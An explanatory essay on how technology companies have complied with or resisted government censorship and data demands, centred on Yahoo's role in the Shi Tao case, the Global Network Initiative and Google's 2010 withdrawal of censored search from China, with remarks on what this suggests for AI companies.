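# How technology companies have resisted or obeyed state censorship demands, and what this predicts about AI companies

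## What governments demand of technology companies and how companies can answer

Governments censor and police the internet largely through private companies. A ministry that wants to remove a video or identify the person behind an anonymous account usually needs the company's help, because the video and the account records are on the company's servers, often in another country. Since the early 2000s, Yahoo and Google have faced such demands in China, Apple in the United States, Britain, China and Russia, and the large social media platforms in Russia and India. Some companies obeyed, a few refused, and many did some of each. Developers of AI chatbots now receive the same kind of demands, and the older cases may offer clues to how they will respond.

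### Five demands

The demands differ in what the company has to do. The examples below are invented unless they name a real government or company.

A takedown order is a government or court instruction to remove content or make it unavailable. For example, a court might order a video site to delete a clip that accuses a provincial governor of taking bribes. Platforms have a strong reason to obey many such orders because they could otherwise lose their safe harbour, a legal rule that protects them from liability for what their users post if they meet certain conditions. Usually, one condition is that the platform removes unlawful material once it knows about it. A platform that ignores the order therefore risks letting plaintiffs and prosecutors pursue it over anything its users post.

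A state can also demand that a company identify a user. Police might ask an email provider who owns the account that sent a leaked memo to a newspaper. A company that wrongly deletes a clip can restore it, but it can't take back a name once the police have it, and the sender may be in prison before a judge looks at the request.

Governments sometimes target tools as well as content. For example, a regulator might tell an app store operator to stop offering VPNs (virtual private networks), which get around national blocking by routing traffic through another country. The regulator objects to what people can reach with the app, even though the app itself may contain nothing illegal.

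Compelled assistance is an order to do or build something for the state. For example, an interior ministry might order a messaging company to write a version of its app that sends the police a copy of every chat. This goes further than an order to delete a clip, look up a name or delist an app, which all concern things the company already has.

In 2016 a court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California, and the company challenged the order. The dispute was not about censorship, but it is relevant here because it shows a company openly refusing to build something for its own government. A tool that engineers build for a terrorism investigation would work just as well on a dissident's phone. *Surveillance Intermediaries* (Rozenshtein, 2018) opens with the episode as an example of how central the regulation of government surveillance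 has become in American politics and law.

The newest demand is to change what an AI system says. A regulator might tell a chatbot company that its model must describe a disputed island as national territory. The company has to retrain the model, filter its answers or offer a localised model (a version adapted to one country's language, law or official preferences), because there is no single file to delete. This work is closer to building something than to deleting it, which makes the Apple case more relevant to AI than it first appears.

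Governments already make demands of AI companies. The Global Network Initiative, an association of companies, investors, academics and civil society groups founded in 2008, collected many examples in its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, launched in October 2025. China requires developers to embed "core socialist values" in training data and to obtain a licence before they release a model. AI companies also face older kinds of demands. Law enforcement agencies in the United States and Britain have sought chatbot logs, and Russia, Turkey and China block some AI services entirely. The Global Network Initiative worries more about rules on training data than about rules on outputs. Rules on outputs can be limited to illegal content, but restrictions on training data are likely to have unintended effects, and the harm may be hard to repair because retraining is difficult.

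### Who is asking, and in what form

A company's home state is the country where it has its headquarters and most of its legal exposure. A host state is any other country where it has users, staff or equipment. For Apple, the United States is the home state and China is a host state. Leverage is what a state can take from a company that refuses its demands, and a home state usually has more of it. A home state can reach the executives and the whole firm, while a host state can usually reach only the local business and the people who work there.

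Companies organise themselves to manage the pressure that officials can put on local employees. For *When national law conflicts with international human rights standards*, Smit, Griffith and McCorquodale interviewed company representatives, mainly in-house lawyers, from internet firms, telecoms operators and other industries in 2017 and 2018. Their interviewees often passed difficult questions from a host state up to headquarters. This puts some distance between the person who decides and the local employees, but officials can still pressure those employees. Some firms try to run their local offices by their own rules, as if they were embassies, but one interviewee pointed out that "a company is not an embassy" and has no immunity.

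Two governments can also make conflicting demands of the same company. When the European Union brought airlines into its carbon trading scheme in 2012, the United States passed a law to stop American carriers from complying. A technology company can face the same conflict if one government orders a disclosure that another forbids.

The form of a demand matters as much as its origin. A legal order is backed by a statute or a court. Informal pressure may be a phone call, a hint about a licence or a public threat to investigate, and Americans call the coercive kind "jawboning". A company can appeal against an order, read it narrowly or publish it, but it has far fewer ways to respond to a phone call. For this reason the Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines* tell member companies to ask for demands in writing, with the legal basis and the name, title and signature of the responsible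 official. The guidelines also tell companies to keep their own records where the law allows oral demands, and to plan for officials who act through third parties to avoid their own country's legal procedures.

The Global Network Initiative sorts government interventions in AI into five types, according to the instrument a government uses. It considers each type at three stages of the industry: infrastructure (chips, data centres, data), development (training and testing models) and deployment (whatever happens once a model is in use).

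| Type of intervention | What it covers | An example from the brief |
|---|---|---|
| "Hard" governance | Binding laws, regulations and court rulings | China's licensing of models before release |
| "Soft" governance | Non-binding standards, guidelines and principles | Singapore's voluntary testing tools, AI Verify |
| Investment | Public money, or incentives for private money | India's funding of translation tools for local languages |
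| Procurement and usage | Conditions a government sets as a buyer or user of AI | A US order of July 2025 that bars federal agencies from buying AI with "top-down ideological bias" |
| Diffuse and informal | General policies that affect AI, and informal pressure on AI firms | A threat by Missouri's attorney general to investigate AI companies over alleged political bias |

Most of this is not censorship, and the brief counts some of it as good for human rights. The table shows that the same demand can reach a company in several ways. Pressure to change what a chatbot says has come through a Chinese licensing rule, an American purchasing condition and threats in a politician's letters. A company's options depend on how the demand is made. It can decline to bid for a government contract and still sell to everyone else, but it cannot lawfully stay in a market without a compulsory licence.

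### How a company can answer

Full compliance means doing everything the order requires, but the company still has some choice. Drawing on Rozenshtein, *Developments in the Law* (2018), a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that companies must obey the law when governments request user data, but they decide how critically to examine each request and how much procedure to insist on before they act.

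Geo-blocking hides content or a service in one country while leaving it available elsewhere. This fits the advice in the Global Network Initiative guidelines to interpret an authority's jurisdiction narrowly. It protects the rest of the world from one country's censor, but the people living under the governor can't see the clip without a VPN.

Over-compliance is removing or refusing more than an order or law requires, as when a video site deletes every clip that mentions a governor. A company may do this without sympathising with him, because when the law is vague and the penalty heavy, deleting too much is less risky than deleting too little. The Global Network Initiative expects companies to over-comply in the same way with laws that make them liable for what AI systems generate.

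A company can also sue, though the Global Network Initiative guidelines describe suing over every demand as "neither practical nor desirable." They suggest choosing cases by the severity of the demand, the cost, the chance of winning and whether the case is part of a larger trend. Without suing, a company can tell the affected user which authority ordered the removal and why, or publish a transparency report, which counts government requests and the company's responses. These reports provide the data for the compliance rate, the share of a government's requests that a company carries out in whole or in part. The rate can be misleading because it depends on which requests a company receives. A company that mostly receives sound requests about fraud will have a high rate, while one that receives thousands of bad requests can have a low rate and still have removed a great deal of political speech.

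A company that withdraws from a market stops taking part in the censorship, but its users there lose the service. In *The Operation of the GNI Principles*, the Global Network Initiative declines to tell its members when to enter or leave a country. Some members argue that they do more for users by staying. The Initiative asks companies to assess the human rights effects before entering or leaving a market where expression and privacy are poorly protected, since leaving can also hurt people. Sometimes the state blocks the service before the company decides whether to leave.

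The last option is to design the product so that the company cannot comply. If a messaging firm encrypts chats so that only the users' phones hold the keys, it has nothing readable to give the police. Rozenshtein calls this "technological unilateralism" and lists it as one of three techniques of resistance. Another is insisting on procedure and litigating, and the third is rallying legislators and the public. Design can work faster than litigation. *Who's Regulating Police Technology?*, in Tech Policy Press, describes how Google shut off a contentious form of police surveillance on its own, while litigation over it was still going on three years later. But design helps mainly against demands for data, and does little for a company whose app the state wants removed from an app store.

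Companies usually combine these responses. The video site could geo-block the clip the day the order arrives, sue to overturn the order a week later, tell the uploader what happened and list the case in its next transparency report. It would be both complying and resisting, so a single label would hide part of what it did. Smit and colleagues found similar mixing in practice. Some firms obeyed a law while lobbying to change it, others put off complying until officials pressed them, and one interviewee spoke of "responsible non-compliance".

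Policy-level resistance is a company's decision to refuse a government demand, carried out through its terms, contracts, lawsuits or withdrawal. People at the company make this decision, and its management can reverse it. When a refusal is trained into an AI model, the model turns down a request during a conversation without any manager considering the case. Changing company policy does not remove that refusal, although the company can retrain or replace the model.

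### When a demand is justified

Some censorship orders are legitimate under international human rights law. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects freedom of expression and allows restrictions only under certain conditions. The standard interpretation, the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), amounts to a four-part test.

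- Legality: the restriction must rest on a public law, precise enough for people to know what it forbids, and the law may not give officials unlimited discretion.
- Legitimate aim: the restriction must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals. No other aim counts.
- Necessity: the state must show the precise threat and a direct and immediate connection between the expression and that threat.
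- Proportionality: the measure must be the least intrusive one that would do the job.

Suppose a court, acting under a published law against incitement, orders a platform to delete one post that gives a witness's home address and urges readers to attack her. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights permits this order because its aim is to protect her rights, the post clearly endangers her, and the order covers nothing else. Article 20 of the Covenant even requires states to prohibit some speech by law, namely propaganda for war and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement.

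The order against the clip about the governor is hard to justify under human rights standards if it rests on a law against disrespecting officials. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that public figures are legitimately open to criticism, and that insulting one does not by itself justify a penalty. It also rejects generic bans on whole sites, so blocking an entire platform to remove one post is disproportionate even if the post is unlawful.

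The Covenant binds states, not companies. The guidance for companies is softer and somewhat contradictory. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, as reproduced in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23*, a business should comply with all applicable laws and also respect human rights. Where the two conflict, it should honour human rights principles "to the greatest extent possible in the circumstances". The Global Network Initiative advises companies to apply the test to each government demand themselves, and to push back or limit their compliance when a demand fails it.

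Smit and colleagues point out that a company that receives a request for customer data does not know what the state knows, so it can hardly weigh the loss of privacy against a danger it cannot assess. In countries with independent judges, a judge is better placed to do that.

So a company can be wrong to resist. Rozenshtein thinks these firms often improve democratic control over surveillance, but he argues that they undermine it when they redesign a product on their own initiative and so prevent the government from using its lawful powers. Compliance is easiest to justify when the order passes the test. It is harder to judge when the order fails but refusal could put local employees in prison. Under the Global Network Initiative guidelines, companies should carry out their commitments in a way consistent with the safety and liberty of their staff, which can mean obeying an order that fails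 the test.

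## Handing over a user's identity in the Shi Tao case

On 20 April 2004, editors at *Contemporary Business News*, a newspaper in the Chinese city of Changsha, told their department heads about a top-secret instruction from the Communist Party and the central government. Shi Tao, a 35-year-old journalist who ran the editorial department, took notes, although a deputy editor-in-chief told him not to. At about 11:30 that night, while alone on duty, he used his Yahoo account to send a summary to Hong Zhesheng, who edited a pro-democracy website in New York. He asked Hong to publish it quickly under the alias "198964", for the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre, 4 June 1989.

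The instruction concerned threats to "stability" before the massacre's fifteenth anniversary. According to the translation of Shi's email in the Committee to Protect Journalists' *IPFA 2005*, the authorities wanted nothing said that departed from central policy, and immediate reports of any contact between journalists in China and democracy activists abroad. Shi's email was such a contact, and Hong's site published it the same day.

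In a *Notice of Evidence Collection* dated 22 April 2004, the Beijing State Security Bureau asked Yahoo's Beijing office for the account's registration details, every login time since 22 February, the matching IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection) and relevant email content. The office complied.

The verdict is translated in *Changsha Intermediate People's Court's Written Judgment* (2005), from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), a US government body. The court used Yahoo's information to tie the IP address in use at 11:32 p.m. on 20 April to the newspaper's telephone number and street address. Colleagues testified that Shi had worked the night shift, so this information came close to identifying him. It is less clear whether Yahoo also handed over the emails. A congressman later said that it had, but the verdict attributes only user information to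 Yahoo.

State security officers detained Shi on 24 November 2004. The court tried him in a closed trial and on 27 April 2005 sentenced him to ten years in prison for illegally providing state secrets to foreigners. Besides Yahoo's data, the court had his notebook, his colleagues' testimony and his confession. But his wife handed over the notebook only after his detention, so Yahoo's data probably mattered more in finding him than in convicting him. He left prison in August 2013, fifteen months early.

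The bureau's request fails the human rights test for restrictions on speech. Under that test, the law must not give officials unlimited discretion, yet the court treated the document as secret because the state's secrecy agency had classified it. The "secret" was a set of political instructions on what the press could say.

### What Yahoo knew

Yahoo's part in the case became public in September 2005, when Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, pointed out the company's name in the verdict, according to CECC's *Yahoo Cited in Court Decision as Providing Evidence*. In February 2006 Yahoo's general counsel, Michael Callahan, testified under oath to two congressional subcommittees that when Yahoo China handed over the data, "we had no information about the nature of the investigation".

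That was wrong, because the bureau had written in its notice that it was investigating a suspected case of illegally providing state secrets to foreign entities. A copy of the notice surfaced on a Chinese-language website in 2007, and the Dui Hua Foundation, a human rights group in San Francisco, translated it and judged it authentic. Joshua Rosenzweig, the foundation's research manager, concluded in *Police Document Sheds Additional Light on Shi Tao Case* (2007) that Yahoo's Beijing office had known at least the general nature of the alleged crime.

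Callahan explained himself at a second hearing on 6 November 2007, transcribed in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Yahoo! Inc.'s Provision of False Information to Congress* (2008). Yahoo's lawyers in Beijing and a regional lawyer in Hong Kong had the notice. The Hong Kong lawyer helped prepare Callahan for the first hearing but did not tell him that the notice mentioned state secrets, because she or he thought it immaterial. Callahan did not recall asking to see the document. He learned what it said in October 2006, while reviewing Yahoo's reply to a privacy investigation in Hong Kong. He included the mention of state secrets in a sworn statement there but did not correct his testimony to Congress. He said it had not occurred to him to do so.

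Callahan stood by his main point, that Yahoo had not known the case was political. He argued that China's state secrets law also covers military, economic and scientific information, and that the notice did not name Shi or mention his profession. This argument is reasonable but limited. In *Yahoo!, the Shi Tao Case, and the Benefit of the Doubt*, Palfrey accepts that companies often cannot know much about why the police want someone's data. He argues that due process makes up for some of that ignorance in the United States, and that the problem is much harder in China.

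But the Beijing office had more information about the request than the words "state secrets". Congressman David Wu compared the agency that sent the notice to the KGB rather than to the ordinary police. The office had also received openly political requests before.

The clearest of these cases concerned Wang Xiaoning, who used Yahoo accounts to circulate writings in favour of multi-party elections. The Dui Hua Foundation's *More Evidence Emerges on Yahoo's Role in Chinese Internet Cases* (2007) describes two notices that the Beijing State Security Bureau sent to Yahoo in April and August 2002. Both gave "suspected inciting subversion" as the reason. Yahoo's office appears to have answered the August notice the same day, and its answer included email messages. A court sentenced Wang to ten years in prison in September 2003. Yahoo also supplied account information in the subversion cases of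 Jiang Lijun and Li Zhi. Later that year, courts sentenced Jiang to four years and Li to eight.

Three dissidents whose data Yahoo had supplied were already in prison when the notice about Shi arrived. Callahan may well not have known this in 2004, since he worked at headquarters and first heard of the Shi case from the press. It is much harder to believe that nobody in the Beijing office could guess what a state security request might lead to.

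### Whether the Beijing office could have refused

Yahoo's other defence was that its staff had no choice. Callahan told the committee that he could not ask local employees to resist lawful demands and risk their own freedom. Tom Lantos, the committee's chairman, objected to the word "lawful", and Callahan conceded that he meant lawful only under Chinese law. The defence is strong if we look only at the day the notice arrived, because few people would say that a clerk or lawyer in Beijing had a duty to go to prison for an unknown account holder.

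Yahoo's own earlier decisions had put those employees in that position, which weakens the defence. Yahoo entered China in 1999 by opening local operations. As Callahan understood it, to get its licence the company had to agree to follow Chinese law, including censorship rules and police demands for information.

Yahoo also let its Beijing office retrieve the account records. If only staff in California had been able to open them, the Beijing employees could have truthfully told the bureau that they had no access. Google later kept user data out of China for this reason. Callahan described the same solution in 2007, when members of Congress asked about Yahoo's plans for Vietnam. He said the company was looking at ways to separate the data, or to arrange its legal structure, so that local police could not reach the data. Yahoo could have considered this before it entered China. Its chief executive,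 Jerry Yang, came close to admitting this when he described the Yahoo of 1999 as "a young company going into a young market".

According to Lantos, Yahoo had no American lawyers in Beijing and no procedure for headquarters to review requests, so the local office handled the notice about Shi alone. The office may have been used to dealing with the security services. Wu told the hearing that Yahoo's Hong Kong lawyer, Eugene Lao, had described designated contacts for both state security and the ordinary police. Callahan said he had never heard of them.

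If headquarters had reviewed the demand, a senior lawyer in California could have asked what the case was about, or offered the registration details and withheld the emails, though refusing would still have been risky. The same-day answer in Wang's case suggests that nobody tried any of this. Keeping the data abroad also gives limited protection, since officials can still threaten local employees, as Russia later did.

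In 2005 Yahoo gave up what control it had over Yahoo China by handing the business to Alibaba, a Chinese company, in exchange for a stake of about 40 per cent, so it still stood to profit from the Chinese business. At the 2007 hearing, Callahan said that Alibaba would now decide how to answer a request like the one about Shi, and that Yahoo would not learn of it. When members asked how often the Chinese authorities had demanded user data, he did not know. He warned that it might be hard to find out, because Yahoo no longer controlled the business and the requests counted as state secrets.

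### The hearing, the settlement and the fund

By the time of the hearing, Yahoo was also facing a lawsuit. JURIST's *Yahoo! exec apologizes for giving Congress false information on China data handover* reports that the World Organization for Human Rights USA filed it in April 2007, accusing Yahoo of aiding human rights abuses. Wang and Shi were plaintiffs. A complaint in Hong Kong failed because the city's Administrative Appeals Board found that Yahoo's Hong Kong company had not breached the privacy ordinance.

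Lantos told Yang and Callahan at the hearing that "while technologically and financially you are giants, morally you are pygmies". Shi's mother and Wang's wife sat behind the two men. Yang apologised to the women, but when Congressman Brad Sherman asked whether Yahoo would pay for the prisoners' humanitarian needs, Yang said only that he was willing to consider it. Callahan confirmed that Yahoo had fired none of the people who briefed him.

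Congressman Chris Smith's bill, the Global Online Freedom Act, would have barred American companies from giving personal data to officials in countries like China unless the US Department of Justice found a legitimate law enforcement purpose. Smith argued that this would protect companies by letting them tell a foreign government that US law forbade them to comply. When Lantos asked Yang whether he would welcome that, Yang supported the bill's goals but said he did not know how it would work in detail. Congress never passed the bill. It might have helped a company whose data was in the United States, but an employee in Beijing with access to the records would have faced two conflicting laws, with only the Chinese police there to enforce theirs.

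Smith also urged Yahoo to settle the lawsuit, and a week later it did. The plaintiffs' organisation, the World Organization for Human Rights USA, announced the agreement in *Yahoo Settles Case Amid Pressure from Congress and Mounting Legal Challenges* (2007). Yahoo compensated the families and put $17.3 million into a fund for people China had imprisoned for expressing their views online. The company entrusted the fund to a foundation run by Harry Wu, who had spent about twenty years in Chinese labour camps and accompanied the families to the hearing.

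In 2017, a year after Wu's death, a group of Chinese dissidents sued Yahoo and the foundation over the fund. They alleged that Wu had spent most of the money on other things, including property and a museum, and that only about $700,000 had gone to help imprisoned online dissidents. They also accused Yahoo of failing to supervise him. A district court dismissed the suit, but in 2020 a federal appeals court in Washington allowed it to proceed.

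Pressure from Yahoo's home government led the company to pay money within a week. It did not free Shi or Wang from prison, and much of the money may never have reached people like them.

### Yahoo's secret fight in the United States

While Congress was criticising Yahoo for obeying the Chinese police, the company was refusing a demand from its own government. The Protect America Act, passed in August 2007, let US officials order companies to hand over the communications of people they believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each person. Yahoo refused, arguing that the directives violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. Later in November 2007, the government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, to force Yahoo to comply.

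The court ruled against Yahoo in April 2008, and the government threatened to seek a fine of $250,000 a day if the company refused to comply. Yahoo began complying in May, and a higher court upheld the directives in August. The public knew almost nothing about the case for years. The higher court published a censored version of its ruling in 2009 without Yahoo's name, and the threatened fine became public only in September 2014, when the government released the case files and Yahoo's new general counsel, Ron Bell, wrote about them.

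Yahoo thus resisted the government with the most power over it and obeyed one with less. Part of the explanation is that the American government threatened to take Yahoo's money, while in China its employees' liberty was at risk. Yahoo could also argue its case in the United States, though only before a secret court. And the lawyers who received the American directive had the authority to refuse it, whereas the notice about Shi never got past the local office. But this is only one comparison, and by late 2007 Yahoo had spent two years under attack over privacy. It might have fought less hard in 2004.

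In both countries the government ended up with the users' data, but the American challenge at least made the U.S. government defend the directives before judges.

### The Global Network Initiative

The Shi Tao case also helped create the main voluntary code for companies that face such demands. Callahan told the 2007 hearing that talks on a code had started after the February 2006 hearing. Yahoo, Google and Microsoft joined the talks, which led to the launch of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in October 2008.

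Companies that join the Global Network Initiative (GNI) commit to implementing its principles on freedom of expression and privacy and accept regular assessments. Outside assessors examine a company's systems and a selection of real cases. GNI's board, which includes other companies and non-company members, then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to implement the principles and improving over time, a test it can pass even if it has complied with bad orders.

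The latest results cover 2025, when six companies completed assessments: Google, Meta, Verizon, Zoom, the African telecoms group MTN and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026), GNI's own summary, is mostly favourable. It reports that Google has tied its human rights council into a senior compliance body and that Meta has a formal route for escalating hard decisions to its chief executive. It also recommends that Zoom set up a dedicated human rights function under senior direction and that Wikimedia write down standard protocols for answering government demands. MTN has a good handbook on digital rights but was advised to simplify it for regional staff who are not experts.

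The advice to MTN applies most directly to what went wrong at Yahoo, where local staff received a dangerous request and nobody referred it to headquarters. A clear handbook might have led them to send the notice about Shi to California, but the decision to keep the account records within the Beijing office's reach mattered more, and a handbook would not have changed that.

At the 2007 hearing, before the code existed, Smith argued that Yahoo's conduct showed why Congress could not rely on an industry code to protect vulnerable people. Congressman Bill Delahunt questioned whether a code "policed by Corporate America" would be enough. Amnesty International and Reporters Without Borders helped draft the code but refused to sign it. Reporters Without Borders objected that the principles would still allow another case like Shi's.

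In 2013 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had helped to found GNI, resigned from it after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. It argued that it could not vouch for companies when US secrecy orders stopped them from telling fellow members what they had handed over. Yahoo's history supports this objection, because Yahoo had lost its surveillance case two months before it helped to launch GNI in October 2008 and could not talk about it.

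GNI has since begun to stagger its assessments, and according to *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (Anjum, 2026), its whole Accountability Committee can now take part in them. This gives critics inside GNI more chances to ask questions, but it does not lift a government's secrecy order.

GNI's membership has grown to 125 organisations and experts, most of them not technology companies. The newest company is AppLogic Networks, a network equipment seller formerly called Sandvine. Like Yahoo, it turned to GNI after harm had been done. In 2024 the US government put Sandvine on a trade blacklist for several months because Egypt had used its products for censorship and surveillance. Legorreta (2026) reports in *GNI Welcomes AppLogic Networks (ALN) as a Member to the Company Constituency* that the company has since committed to focusing on democracies.

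Among the large AI developers, Google, Meta and Microsoft are members, and Microsoft was assessed in 2026. All three joined because of older services such as email, search and social media. The assessments are starting to cover AI, including how companies respond when governments intervene in it. But the companies Anjum lists for 2025 and 2026 include no specialist AI developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

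## Google's withdrawal from censored search in China

Google launched a censored search engine for China, google.cn, in January 2006. In 2010 it stopped censoring the results and sent its Chinese users to a site in Hong Kong. This is probably the best-known case of a technology company giving up a service in a large market rather than censor it. But Google kept other business there, and it later worked on a new censored search engine for China.

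### The 2006 bargain

Google had offered a Chinese-language version of Google.com since 2000, from servers outside China. The Chinese authorities blocked it for about two weeks in the autumn of 2002, and service remained poor afterwards. Elliot Schrage, a Google vice president, testified at the February 2006 hearing where Yahoo's general counsel also appeared. According to his *Testimony of Google Inc* (2006), users in China could not reach Google.com about 10 per cent of the time, and its pages took more than seven times as long to load as those of Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. Baidu's market share had grown from 2.5 per cent in 2003 to 46 per cent in 2005, while Google's had fallen below 30 per cent.

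Schrage blamed most of the delay on filtering at the gateways that carry internet traffic into China. Google could avoid the gateways by putting servers inside the country, but that required a licence, and licence holders had to remove links to illegal content.

Google took the licence and set itself three limits. It would tell users whenever it had removed results from a page, and it would keep the unfiltered Google.com available. It would also not host Gmail or its blogging service, Blogger, in China, to avoid ending up in Yahoo's position in the Shi Tao case.

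Google mainly argued that a censored service would give Chinese users more information than a slow and unreliable one. Schrage estimated that Google would have to remove results for fewer than 2 per cent of Chinese searches. *Google in China* (McLaughlin, 2006), a post on the company's blog, admitted that filtering compromised Google's mission but argued that failing to serve a fifth of the world's population would compromise it far more.

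The 2 per cent figure understates how much the censorship mattered, because it gives a search for tomorrow's weather the same weight as a search for the Tiananmen massacre. The government wanted to control a small number of politically important searches and did not need to censor the rest.

Human Rights Watch, a campaign group based in New York, argued in August 2006 that companies had options besides obeying or leaving. They could choose which products to offer, refuse some demands and lobby together against censorship rules. It wanted a law and an industry code to bind all the companies, so that China could not easily punish one for refusing. It complained that none of the companies it studied seemed to have actively resisted.

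The Chinese government had not given Google a list of sites to block on google.cn. Human Rights Watch described how Google's staff made their own list by testing which search terms and web addresses Chinese internet providers blocked. The OpenNet Initiative, a research project on internet filtering, reported in *Google.cn Filtering* (2006) that google.cn left out entire sites, including BBC News, Human Rights Watch and everything on Geocities, which hosted free personal web pages. Google did not publish its list or explain which laws the banned pages broke, so outsiders could not tell how much it removed beyond what the government required. Google also told Chinese users less about removals than it told users in France and Germany, who saw how many results had been removed and a link to information about the legal request. Chinese users saw only a general statement that the results were incomplete.

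Still, Human Rights Watch found that google.cn showed much more information about sensitive political and religious subjects than its Chinese competitors did, which supports part of Google's case.

Google's promise to keep Google.com available was harder to fulfill because it depended on the Chinese authorities. Some Chinese bloggers had worried that a censored Google would make it easier to block the uncensored one. Around the Tiananmen anniversary in June 2006, users in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou reported that they could not open Google.com, although google.cn worked normally. A few days later, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told reporters that perhaps "the principled approach makes more sense", though he was not yet ready to withdraw.

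### From the intrusion to the licence renewal

In mid-December 2009 Google discovered that attackers in China had broken into its network and stolen intellectual property. David Drummond, its chief legal officer, described the attack in a statement on 12 January 2010, which the Economic Observer's *Google to Stop Censoring Search Results in China* reproduces in full. The attackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google believed that one of their main aims was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They apparently got into only two accounts and saw details such as the creation date and subject lines, but not the emails themselves. Google separately found that outsiders were routinely reading the accounts of dozens of other supporters of human rights in China, probably after stealing their passwords or infecting their computers.

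Drummond then announced that Google was no longer willing to censor google.cn. The company would discuss with the government whether it could legally run an unfiltered search engine, and it accepted that it might have to close the site and perhaps its Chinese offices.

The Chinese government replied that foreign internet companies were welcome if they obeyed the law. On 21 January Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, sided with Google, urging China to investigate the attacks and calling on American technology firms not to support censorship. Google's talks with Beijing failed on the main point, self-censorship. Google said officials had made it "crystal clear" that this was a legal requirement and not open to negotiation.

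On 22 March Google stopped censoring its web, news and image search in China. It redirected visitors from google.cn to google.com.hk, which offered uncensored results in the simplified characters used on the mainland. Hong Kong is part of China but had its own legal system, and Google considered the arrangement entirely legal. The state could still filter the traffic at its gateways, as it had before 2006, but it would have to do so without Google's help.

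Google also stressed that its executives in the United States had made and carried out all these decisions, and that nobody should hold its employees in China responsible.

The official in charge of the internet bureau at China's State Council Information Office called Google's move "totally wrong" and accused the company of breaking a written promise to filter its results, according to the AFP news agency's report *Google stops China censorship, Beijing condemns move* (2010).

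Google's licence was due to expire on 30 June, and officials warned that they would not renew it if google.cn kept automatically redirecting visitors to Google's Hong Kong site. CircleID's *Google License to Operate in China Renewed* quotes Google's explanation that it could not run a commercial site like google.cn without the licence. So Google replaced the redirect with a landing page (Leung, 2010, *Google compromises to avoid total shut down in China*), and visitors who clicked on it went to the Hong Kong site. The government renewed the licence in July, and Chinese state media reported that the company operating google.cn had promised to obey Chinese law and provide no illegal content.

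The extra click let the authorities say that the site they had licensed did not carry uncensored search, while Google could still offer it from Hong Kong.

Google only partly left China in 2010. It stopped censoring search, but it planned to keep its research and development work and a sales team there. It also kept its licence and the google.cn address. According to *Google gets Chinese license* (Weintraub, 2010), the new page linked to Google's music, translation and product search services.

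### Why Google stopped

The break-in explains when Google made its decision better than why. Google could have repaired its security and moved sensitive work out of China while continuing to filter search results. In the January statement, Drummond also cited the surveillance of activists and a year of growing restrictions on online speech. Brin called the attack the "straw that broke the camel's back" in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, summarised in the Benton Institute's *Brin Drove Google's Pullback*.

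Tighter censorship gave Google a reason to doubt that censoring its results to operate in China was worthwhile. According to China Digital Times, Brin said in the same interview that the government had begun to censor more and interfere more with Google's business after the 2008 Beijing Olympics. In June 2009 officials accused Google of failing to filter pornography, and its services then suffered outages. By early 2010 the authorities were also persistently blocking YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Google had said in 2006 that it would reconsider its approach if it could not achieve its aims, and Drummond repeated that promise when he announced the change.

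But Google's leaders disagreed about what to do. Fortune (2010) reported that Brin overruled Eric Schmidt, the chief executive, and other senior managers. Brin, who had left the Soviet Union as a child, said he saw "earmarks of totalitarianism" in China's surveillance of dissidents. Weintraub (2011), in *Did the China decision mark the beginning of the end for Eric Schmidt?*, retells the journalist Ken Auletta's account, in which the other founder, Larry Page, sided with Brin while Schmidt wanted to stay. Google might well have continued to comply if Schmidt had had the final say.

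There is only weak evidence for the more cynical explanation that Google was losing to Baidu and wanted a flattering reason to give up. This is partly because estimates of Google's market share differ so much. Tech Wire Asia's *Baidu widens search market share over Google, Bing and Yahoo in 2009* (2010) reported a local firm's estimate that Google handled 18.9 per cent of searches in 2009, slightly less than the year before, and Baidu 76 per cent. The analytics company StatCounter estimated that Google's share rose from 30 to 43 per cent in the second half of 2009, according to Silicon Republic's *Google gained market share in China in past six months* (2010). Testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2010), a body that advises Congress, put Google's share of search revenue at 15 per cent in mid-2006 and more than a third by the end of 2009.

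Google was therefore well behind Baidu, but probably not failing. Its position matters more for estimating how much money the refusal cost. *Google loses out in Chinese search engine market* (2010) reports that the entire Chinese search market was worth about $394 million in the second quarter of 2010. Google's share was 24.2 per cent, or a little under $100 million if the share refers to revenue. That was a small part of Google's business, though its managers also had to consider the market's future growth. Apple, which had far more to lose in China, decided to stay.

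### What the withdrawal achieved

The clearest result was that Google stopped censoring search for the Chinese government. Human rights groups and some Chinese dissidents welcomed this. Sharon Hom, who ran Human Rights in China, said Google had technically stayed in the country while ending the censorship.

Chinese policy did not change, however, and Google lost most of its users. The research firm Analysys International estimated that Google's market share fell from 30.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2010 to 19.6 per cent in the fourth, while Baidu's rose from 64 to 75.5 per cent (*Baidu edges ahead in Chinese online market*, 2011, and the earlier report on the second quarter). By 2013 Google's share was 1.7 per cent, according to Analysys figures in *Panda Games* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2018).

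The authorities made Google's services increasingly hard to reach over these years, and on 1 June 2014 they blocked the search engine and its related services altogether. The block was still in place in 2025, when *Google and China's Trade* (Hu and Li, 2025) used it to ensure that the Google searches it studied came from outside the mainland.

It is hard to say how much of this Google could have prevented by continuing to censor. Microsoft's search engine survived in China while censoring its results, so Google's might have survived too. But Google had suffered outages even while it complied, and officials might have demanded more censorship later.

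### What people in China lost with Google

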